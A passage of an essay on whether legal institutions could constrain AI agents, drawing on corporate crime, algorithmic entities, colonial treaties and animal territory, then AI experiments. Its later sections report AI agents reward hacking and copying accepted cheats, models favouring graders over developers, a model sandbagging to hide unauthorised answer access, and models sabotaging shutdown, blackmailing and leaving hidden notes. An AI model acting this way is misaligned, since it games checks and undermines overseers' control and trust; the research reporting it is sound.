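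The study covers 272 public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, of which 51, or 19%, faced prosecution more than once. The bank HSBC, for example, admitted in 2012 to helping drug cartels launder money and paid $1.9 billion. It later made a second agreement with prosecutors over currency fraud, and in 2019 a third for helping Americans evade tax. Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, and one-time offenders an average of $122 million. But the repeat offenders were much larger, so their fines came to 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders.

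These percentages make it likely that the fines were too low, because a bank with millions of customers can usually gain more from a fraud than a small firm can. They don't prove it, because Becker's rule compares a fine with the gain from the offence, not with the offender's wealth.

Company size may also explain much of the repeat offending. Suppose every employee has a one in a million chance each year of committing a crime that leads to the employer's prosecution. Over 18 years, a firm of 1,000 people would have about a 0.02% chance of two or more prosecutions, while a firm of 200,000 equally honest people would have an 87% chance. Monaco (2021) said in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* that 10–20% of recent significant corporate settlements were with companies that had settled before. But the US government does not measure corporate crime the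 way it measures burglary, so nobody knows how often companies offend.

Severe punishment alone seems to do little to deter corporate crime. According to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, ten studies taken together found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on company-level crime. These studies compared companies at a single point in time, so they may understate the effect if regulators punish most where companies behave worst. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred them consistently. Regulatory policy includes inspections, so its effect fits the finding that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

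The threat of closing a company has a different weakness. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying papers about its client Enron. As Ainslie recounts in *Indicting corporations revisited*, the sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. But the firm had agreed to stop auditing public companies, which in effect closed it, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

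The yearly number of cases that prosecutors settled with companies without a conviction rose about tenfold between 2005 and 2015. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2013) argues that prosecutors should seek convictions more often, because convictions rarely do the damage people feared. But a penalty loses force when officials are reluctant to use it for fear of hurting too many bystanders, and they might be just as reluctant to switch off an AI system that hospitals and banks relied on.

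The largest difference between a company and an artificial agent is that people make the company's decisions, and a court can jail them, though it seldom does. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* cites Brandon Garrett's research on settlements without a conviction from 2001 to 2014. Only 34% of these settlements involved charges against individuals, and 31% of the 414 people charged went to prison. Even a small risk of prison may still frighten a manager with a family and a career, and having people inside a company restrains it in other ways too.

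Companies show that an artificial person can own property and keep contracts under ordinary courts. But companies act through employees who can feel shame or go to jail, so they are much weaker evidence that an artificial agent with no people inside it could do the same. A bank, for example, can't launder money for years unless many employees go along with it. Any of them may refuse out of conscience or report it for gain, since the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it recovers in large cases.

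### Companies that software runs

The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how to set up a limited liability company (LLC) with no people in it. An LLC is an American business form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A founder creates an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires it to follow a particular program's decisions. The founder then transfers the program and its hardware to the company and resigns. If the law requires every LLC to have a member, the founder can create two, make each the sole member of the other, and leave both.

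LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that companies without human controllers would threaten humanity. He thinks ordinary Delaware corporations could work this way, and he tested part of this by registering one with no board of directors and an LLC as its manager. In his view, such a company would be more ruthless than one controlled by people, because even a callous person would stop somewhere. It would also be harder to deter, since the state could not threaten to jail anyone.

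His third reason is copying. He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning these companies. A company that copied itself into all ten could expect one copy to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one copy surviving would be about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

LoPucki is right about copying, but he goes too far when he calls these entities "impossible to punish". He says nobody could deter one from its goals, as distinct from particular means of reaching them. But law mostly restricts means, and a court could threaten to take whatever the entity needed for its goal, such as the machines and bank balance of a program that ran a vending business. LoPucki's claim holds for an entity that spends everything on a single attack, because the court would have nothing left to take.

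Bayern argued in earlier articles that his technique adds little danger, because a program can already do most of these things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answers that this person matters because the police could arrest them. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) leaves the general question of danger for another time and mainly answers Matthew Scherer, who expected courts to reject the technique. But Bayern points out that regulators could still control such a company, creditors could sue it and the state could dissolve it. It would lose any lawsuit it failed to answer.

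LoPucki doubts that governments would use these powers. Governments earn money by selling company charters, and a company can register in one place and trade in another, so a strict government mostly loses customers. Many governments also don't know who controls the companies they register. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill requiring American companies to name their real owners had a 1% chance of passing. That was too pessimistic about Congress, which passed such a law in 2021. But he was largely right about how hard the reform would be, since the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025.

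His argument and Bayern's replies are predictions, made without any record of such companies to study. Their dispute isolates the question of whether the threat of losing assets would be enough on its own, which the record of ordinary companies cannot settle. The threat would probably work on a program that had a lasting business and was registered where a court could find all its copies and accounts. Registration today often does not provide that kind of information even about humans.

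### Conquered peoples and their treaties

In encounters between unequal societies, both sides have human minds, but one has more power. Assadi uses these encounters to argue that conquerors seldom took everything. Historians' accounts support him on India, but much less on Tasmania and the Cherokee.

The British settled Tasmania in 1803. Fighting over land grew into the Black War, which by common estimates killed more than 200 colonists and 600 to 900 Aboriginal people between the mid-1820s and 1832. Keith Windschuttle disputes these figures and puts the Aboriginal deaths much lower. The law formally protected both sides. Around 1830 Governor George Arthur's officials put up painted boards that showed him hanging an Aboriginal man for spearing a settler and a settler for shooting an Aboriginal man. But the courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826 and never tried a colonist for killing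 an Aboriginal person.

*The case for AI property rights* presents Tasmania as the clearest case of total expropriation that made sense for the conquerors, and explains it partly by the lack of any Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues instead that the last fighting groups stopped fighting after talks with the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, who made them promises. In 1846 survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement and had kept their side of it. The authorities had sent about 200 people to the island, and only 47 remained when the settlement closed in 1847. Aboriginal Tasmanians living today descend from other families.

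If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians were strong enough to make the British negotiate. But once they had stopped fighting and moved to an island, they could no longer threaten the British, so they could not make them keep the agreement. Powell's model predicts the same problem for any agreement that makes one side much weaker.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi because they already shared much of the Americans' legal and economic system. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them the lands they had not given up. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and commercial farms, some of which used slaves. Georgia nevertheless extended its laws over their territory and barred them from testifying against white people. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia kept enforcing them, and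 that same year gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery.

*The Cherokee Nation and the Trail of Tears* (2007), by Theda Perdue and Michael Green, describes how the Cherokee lost their land. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving it up, against the wishes of the elected government and most of the people. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers began rounding up the Cherokee in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

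Assadi blames removal on racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He considers the policy irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. But a seizure can leave a nation worse off and still benefit the people who push for it. Taxpayers paid more than $30 million for the war to expel the Seminoles from Florida, and about 1,500 American servicemen died in it, while the winners of Georgia's lottery got farms.

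The Cherokee case also roughly tests whether robbing a weak group makes the strong distrust one another. If it did, white Americans should have become warier of investing in land. Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that New York financiers instead put money into land that the Creeks and Chickasaws were losing. Federal land sales rose from about $5 million in 1834 to $25 million in 1836. Cheap credit drove much of that boom, and many of the sales were elsewhere, so the figures don't show that dispossession encouraged investment, but they make it hard to believe that dispossession caused much alarm. White buyers could see that it was aimed at Indians and not at them, as Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the argument would predict.

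The great rebellion of 1857 changed British policy in India. Before it, the East India Company had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Some dispossessed rulers joined the rebellion, while many princes who still had thrones helped the British or stayed out. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to honour the princes' treaties, and her government soon let them adopt heirs. More than 500 princely states, with about two fifths of India's territory, lasted until 1947.

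Barbara Ramusack's *The Indian Princes and Their States* (2004) describes this as indirect rule, in which the princes governed cheaply on Britain's behalf. Indirect rule did not make them independent. In 1875 the British deposed the ruler of Baroda, but they put a boy from his family on the throne and left the state in place. The protection weakened when the British left. India's army took Hyderabad in 1948, and in 1971 parliament abolished the yearly payments that the constitution had promised the former rulers.

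| Weaker side | What it could offer or threaten | Who could enforce its rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Raids, until they stopped fighting | Colonial courts, which never tried a settler for killing one of them | They lost all their land |
| Cherokee | Trade and farm produce, but settlers wanted the land itself | A Supreme Court whose ruling Georgia ignored | They lost their eastern land and rebuilt their government in the west |
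| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Cheap local government and help against rebels | The British government, which gained by keeping its word | They kept their thrones and much of their revenue |

In each case the stronger side kept using property, contract and courts among its own members, however it treated the weaker side. Treaties protected the weaker side only as long as the stronger side benefited from keeping them, and even a ruling from the highest court did not help when no one with soldiers would enforce it. Assadi's own example on AXRP fits this pattern: an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the people of conquered China instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. The argument saved the farmers because they grew something worth taxing.

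### Whether mass seizure wrecks an economy

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins those who carry it out is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and suppressed private trade from 1918 to 1921. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.* (1969) gives a similar figure for large-scale industry, which in 1921 produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913.

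Any comparison of 1921 with 1913 also includes the effects of the First World War, two revolutions, a civil war, a blockade and a drought. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed national income year by year in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011). Income per head fell by about a fifth between 1913 and 1917, and by 1919 it was less than half the 1913 level. Most of the fall therefore came after the Bolsheviks took power, but so did the civil war, and national totals can't separate the effects of Bolshevik rule from those of the war.

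The peasants' behaviour is better evidence. The state took whatever grain it judged they did not need and gave them little in return, so many sowed less. In March 1921 Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left, and farming recovered over the next few years. Peace also helped the recovery, but the smaller sowings fit Assadi's point that people work less when they expect to lose what they produce.

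This damage happened because the victims worked. Humans who lived on dividends in an economy run by machines would produce nothing, so robbing them would not reduce output. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison, because the landlords had mostly lived on rent while tenants did the farming. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell most of the land they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The share of farmland under tenants fell from about 46% to 10%. Japanese agriculture did not collapse, and the economy grew rapidly in the 1950s.

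Japan shows that a government can take nearly all of one group's income-producing property without making everyone else too frightened to work. The rules specified whose land would be taken and how much a resident landlord could keep, so a shopkeeper had little reason to think he was next. Assadi still has a partial defence. The land went to the people who farmed it, which gave them more reason to improve it, and an occupying army backed the new rules. AI systems that divided up human shares would have no such army above them to guarantee that the seizures would stop. Their fear of being next would have to come from that lack of a guarantee, since they would lose nothing if the victims stopped working.

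### Butterflies and the first occupant

Animals show how simple a mind can be and still respect possession. In the 1970s, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Parker asked how animals might settle disputes over territory without fighting. Suppose an animal gains 40 points from winning a territory and loses 60 from an injury. If two equally matched animals fight, each has an even chance of winning the territory or getting hurt, so each loses an average of 10 points, since (40 − 60)/2 = −10.

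Animals can avoid this with a simple strategy that Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", in which they fight as the occupant and retreat as the intruder. Suppose every animal follows it and each is the occupant half the time. The table shows how an animal does against such a population.

| Its strategy | As occupant | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight only as occupant | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always fight | 40 | −10 | 15 |
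| Never fight | 20 | 0 | 10 |

An occupant that never fights gets 20 because the intruder will not start a fight either. The two only display at each other, and each wins half the time. Since neither of the other strategies does better than 20, the rule is an equilibrium, and natural selection can maintain it in animals that have no concept of ownership.

The opposite rule, under which the intruder always wins, gives the same averages and is just as stable in this model. Maynard Smith mentioned a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, that may behave this way. When one spider enters another's hole, the occupant leaves and looks for a new hole. So a population can settle on a rule just because everyone else follows it, as with any focal point.

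The rule depends on fights being dangerous to both sides. If the loss from an injury were only 30, an animal that always fought would average 22.5 and would spread. Unequal strength also undermines the rule. With the original figures, an intruder gains on average by attacking once its chance of winning exceeds 60%, since 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60. Even a fairly small advantage is therefore enough, unless fighting has other drawbacks.

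Nick Davies seemed to find the bourgeois rule in nature. In a 1978 study near Oxford, he watched male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they wait for females. When an intruder arrived, the two males spiralled upwards for a few seconds, and the resident always kept the patch. Davies then netted residents, let other males take over their patches, and released the original residents, which lost to the newcomers. When he got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, so that both behaved as residents, their spiral flights lasted about ten times as long.

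Later researchers questioned what the experiment showed. Per-Olof Wickman and Christer Wiklund (1983) studied the same species in Sweden and found that original residents often won their patches back. Alasdair Stutt and Pat Willmer (1998) proposed that residents win because they have been sitting in the sun and are warmer, which would also explain why males that had cooled in Davies's net lost. Darrell Kemp and Wiklund (2004) doubted the temperature explanation too, and suggested that the more aggressive males are the ones that become residents. The model's mathematics is still sound, but its most famous example may reflect fighting ability more than a convention.

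Experiments with monkeys give better evidence that animals sometimes respect a weaker possessor. Hans Kummer and Marina Cords (1991) gave low-ranking long-tailed macaques a tube containing raisins and then let in a higher-ranking one. The dominant monkey usually left the tube alone if its holder could carry it about, but often took it if it was fixed in place. Physical control seems to have mattered more than who had the tube first. If artificial agents treated property the same way, they might not respect the wealth of humans who own shares recorded on a computer that somebody else maintains.

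Even where animals follow the bourgeois rule, it provides much less than law does. Davies's first butterfly lost its patch because someone had forcibly removed the butterfly, and the rule then favoured the one that had moved in. A court would have given the patch back. The rule doesn't protect absent owners, allow territory to be sold or make promises binding, and no third animal helps the victim. Artificial agents could probably respect possession to this extent without anything like a conscience. Hanson's retired humans, living on savings that others look after, would need almost everything the rule leaves out.

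### Choosing the cases

The three comparisons support Hanson on peace among the agents more than on peace with humans. Companies trade under law without having a conscience, and animals with no concept of a right can leave one another's territory alone. But in both cases, order depends on the parties being able to hurt one another or on a state stronger than any of them. The colonial cases show how readily an orderly society can exclude people who can't hurt it and have no stronger state to protect them. This happened even though some of the conquerors had consciences. Missionaries went to prison for the Cherokee, and the law that authorised removal passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. Artificial agents without a conscience would lack even that restraint, though they might also lack the racial hatred that drove some of the land seizures.

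None of these cases combines all three differences. The companies had humans inside and a stronger state above them, the conquerors were human, and the butterflies were about equal in strength. An agent with an alien mind, no human staff and more power than the police would combine them, and their effects might interact. For example, a company's lack of human employees matters little while inspectors can examine its accounts, but a great deal once it can keep them out.

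Another problem is that debaters can choose cases that suit their argument. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Indian nations between 1778 and 1871. If only one in ten had protected the weaker side, an optimist could still cite 37 successes, and a pessimist could cite more than 300 failures. The cases of Tasmania and Hyderabad don't show how common their outcomes were. The surviving evidence is also uneven, because conquerors wrote most of the records and undetected corporate crimes leave no record of prosecution.

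A fairer method would be to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. Historians could take every one of those treaties and record what each side could offer or threaten, who could enforce the terms and how long the weaker side kept its land. They could also use cases decided by chance. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), Lakshmi Iyer used the fact that the British annexed some states because a ruler happened to die without a natural heir. She found that areas under direct British rule later had fewer schools, health centres and roads. Researchers could use the same deaths to test whether annexing one state made lenders and merchants elsewhere in India fear for their own property, as Assadi's argument requires.

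## Tests and incidents with present AI agents

Researchers can study how rules affect AI agents by running copies of one model under different rules, whereas historians have to find cases that chance decided, such as the death of a ruler without an heir. Most experiments on AI agents use language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from a vast amount of human writing and are then trained on tasks scored by people or other programs. A language model works as an agent when it can use tools and carry out a plan over many steps.

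### Who answers for an AI agent

Nobody can sue an AI agent today. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes AI systems as tools and property, with makers responsible for the harm the systems cause and users responsible for misuse. If a program makes a bad deal online, the deal binds its user, as if the user had made the mistake.

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so yet. If a driverless car were a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing and so could not pay. In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. Chesterman's objection is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property, because a court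 could take that property to pay damages.

Courts and trading partners also need to know which agent they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that market institutions were built for people. American firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and credit agencies depend on borrowers having a legal identity. AI agents have no such registration. One option is to make a registered human or company liable for everything an agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are starting to give agents instructions as general as "go make $1 million". Another option is to let agents own assets, which a court could seize.

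An agent's reputation restrains it only if it can't rewrite its own record, so a boycott like the one Hadfield and Weingast described would need records that the agents can't alter. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which players can tamper with their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down when the players are long-lived, but it can sometimes survive when their lifespans are moderate.

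O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They worry that a government could staff itself with "AI henchmen" that would carry out unlawful commands many human officials would resist. Suing afterwards would be a poor remedy, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. Earlier writers imagined translating a few statutes into computer code, but current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language and look up changes in the law.

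Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central idea of law-following AI as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning an agent could have duties without the full rights of a person. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop the proposal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

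Hanson's machines keep the law because they would lose something they want by breaking it, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to give agents a strong motivation to obey it. Developers would again face Chalmers's problem of giving machines the right values, though with a narrower target. Law has the advantage of being written down, so people can check an agent's conduct against it. But O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default, and an agent that obeyed every law would protect humans only as long as the laws did.

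### A written ban and a fine

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations in which this happened, and evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Such collusion is a kind of peace among the agents at their customers' expense, so it tests whether outside rules can protect humans.

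In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much of two goods to produce. The more they produce of a good, the lower its price. An invented example shows why they might collude. Suppose each good's price is 120 minus the total quantity produced, and production costs nothing. If the firms compete in both goods, each produces 40 of each good, the price is 40, and each firm earns 3,200. If they divide the market and make one good each, each firm produces 60, the price is 50% higher at 60, and each firm earns 3,600.

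Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the simulation 90 times without a rule against collusion and 90 times with a written ban in each firm's instructions. In another 90 runs, one program checked the output figures for signs of collusion, and a second could punish the firms. It started with warnings, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit. It could also suspend a firm for several rounds. A firm that went back to competing earned credits against later fines, and both firms read a public notice of their status each round.

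The collusion score runs from 0, for no sign of a divided market, to 4, for a severely divided one.

| Rule in force | Average collusion score | Runs scoring 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 69% |
| Monitoring, fines and suspension | 1.82 | 24% |

The share of runs with a score of 4 fell from 50% without rules to 5.6% with enforcement. The average score improved in all six pairings, three of a model with itself and three of models from different companies. If enforcement had made no difference, all six would have moved in the same direction only about one time in 32.

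The result fits Becker's rule. In the invented market, dividing the goods earns each firm an extra 400, while the lowest fine would cost it 1,260. That fine would deter a risk-neutral firm if the monitoring program caught it more than about 32% of the time. The written ban carried no penalty, and the firms largely ignored it.

Enforcement was easier here than it would be in a real market. The enforcers were fixed programs that the firms could not bribe, so the problem of Kant's devils did not arise. Unlike most legislatures, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were also able to test several schedules of fines in the same market before choosing one.

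Their score also has a weakness. It measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, the same two things the monitoring program checked. Two firms that kept making both goods but cut their output together could therefore score as competitive while buyers paid more. The rules also counted a market as recovered once its concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, fell to 0.65, which two firms can reach with a split of about 77% to 23%. The fines clearly changed what the firms did, but the fall in the score may overstate what buyers gained.

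### Agents that have to do their own punishing

An outside program won't always be there to collect fines, so researchers have also tested whether AI agents will pay to punish one another. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, smaller language models tended to use up a shared resource, but the agents had no option to pay for penalties. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents that option in a version of the public-goods game.

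Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined a group either with or without sanctions, and decided how much to put into its group's fund. The fund grew by 60% and was split equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent that contributed nothing ended up about 15 tokens better off than if it had contributed all 20. Members of the group with sanctions each got another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so if the other six agents each spent one token punishing a free rider, it lost 18 tokens, more than it had gained by not contributing.

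The table compares some of the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier study.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
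| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often struggle to cooperate. The results for the two o1 models support this, but o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than five tokens. It mostly contributed a middling amount, whatever happened. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and o1-preview played only one game, so the figures are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

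The model o1-mini resembled the selfish agent of economic models. It chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, and in the group without them it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The agents that most needed restraint avoided it, so an institution that agents can decline to join might mainly restrain those that would have behaved well anyway.

The results from the cooperative models don't show that penalties work either, because GPT-4o never punished anyone and Llama hardly did. A reward in this game costs the giver one token and gives the recipient one, so it would take 16 tokens of reward to outweigh the 15 tokens that free-riding saves, compared with six tokens of punishment. These models mostly justified contributing by its benefit to the group, and they may have contributed largely without any sanctions.

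Contracts offer agents a way to cooperate without any of them having to choose to punish. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2022 experiment by Haupt and colleagues in which artificial agents cooperated better once they could make formal contracts with one another. Hadfield and Koh also describe how two agents that can read each other's programs before acting can each adopt a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In Salib and Goldstein's sale, both sides would then perform and earn 3. If one agent switched to a cheating program, it would no longer be a copy, so the other would refuse to perform and the cheat would earn 1. This method needs no court, but human traders can't use it because they have no program to show.

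### How one accepted cheat spread

The simulated firms could foresee the fines. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents do when a written rule forbids an action but the automatic check allows it. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored.

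Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. When lone agents read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not read that statement.

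Some agents copied cheats even after they had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that its author had been penalized, and cheating fell from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, or the record may just show them a method that works. Agents copied the same code much more often when the label said "accepted", which supports the first. Many copied it even after a rejection, which supports the second. Both probably contribute. To the extent that the first is right, the agents behaved as if the check's verdict, not the written rule, determined what was allowed. Hart required judges to share a test of which rules count, and these agents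 converged on the wrong test.

The effect also depended on the order of events. A warning from an honest teammate kept cheating down to 20% when the record gave the cheat no label, but cheating reached 82% despite the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. An early public verdict may therefore prevent more cheating than a later correction, so any court among such agents would have reason to act fast.

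Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. It is unclear why the first problem was so much more vulnerable to cheating.

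The habit also stayed mostly within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A court might therefore have more success replacing such an agent with a fresh copy than trying to reform it.

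By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, its rate of cheating would be below about 3.5% with 95% confidence, but they were not fully independent because they came from repeated runs of a small set of problems. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Still, the result shows that an agent can keep a rule while a teammate benefits from breaking it.

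None of Vaid's agents stood to lose anything by cheating. The audit's penalty applied to somebody else, and the record did not say what it was. His experiments therefore test whether agents respect a rule and are influenced by example, not whether penalties deter them. Penalties worked much better in the simulated market, where they came out of each firm's own profit.

### Whether such an agent obeys the law or its enforcer

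In both Vaid's experiments and the simulated market, most agents responded more to what the scoring favoured than to a written rule. Training may encourage this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores from a program called a grader. A model can score well by pursuing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

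*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in training and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

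The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did in 14 coding tests, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, training changed the model's behaviour much less.

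The late version resembles Holmes's bad man, who treats a duty as a prediction of what a court will do. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could write code just to pass its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Such an agent would do what the enforcer wanted, so it would follow the law only where the enforcer did.

A model that seeks a grader's approval may also be harder to govern than the bad man, who wants money and freedom, which any court can take. If the model wanted approval for its own sake, it might not mind a fine unless the fine affected its score. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could instead seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. That model would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect what it wanted. If no grader were present, neither kind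 of model would have approval to seek, so the training would give little assurance of how it would behave.

The two figures for the late version suggest that much depends on the enforcer. Suppose an agent broke promises at those rates, and its grader favoured honesty in nine tasks out of ten and finishing the job in the tenth. The agent would break its promise in about 17% of all tasks, and most of the breaches would come from the tenth of tasks where the grader favoured finishing the job. A law that held developers responsible for what their graders reward could therefore do more good than one addressed to the agent. It would work while developers controlled the training, but would become less effective if agents later trained themselves or one another.

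Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, which are not the product OpenAI released. Other evidence casts doubt on whether the problem is universal. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's makers publish versions from before and after this kind of training. This was one person's attempt on one model, and the two models' training may have differed in many ways. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests. The gains extended to subjects outside the training and persisted when testers tried to undermine them. Reinforcement learning may therefore either cause the problem or improve behaviour, depending on what it rewards.

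Researchers have started to study which conditions favour which result. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every setting, while a trick learned in one setting is useless in the next. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on different models and training set-ups. If *Physics of RL* is right about varied training, the broad training that makes an agent useful in many jobs could also make it more attentive to whoever is scoring it.

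Buyers select agents too. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply too fast, and nobody can reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome they take over, all production goes into making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens without any robbery or breach of contract, so selection could eliminate humans' share of an economy even if it remained orderly.

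### Concealment and resistance to shutdown

Some models have also hidden their cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model's answers often described it as harmful.

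Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which models resisted human control. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. A Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

If an agent acts as if shutdown were a loss, a court has something to threaten it with. But the agent also has a reason to resist the people who would carry out the threat, and these models did resist. The cases can't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary work.

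### Test subjects that know they are being watched

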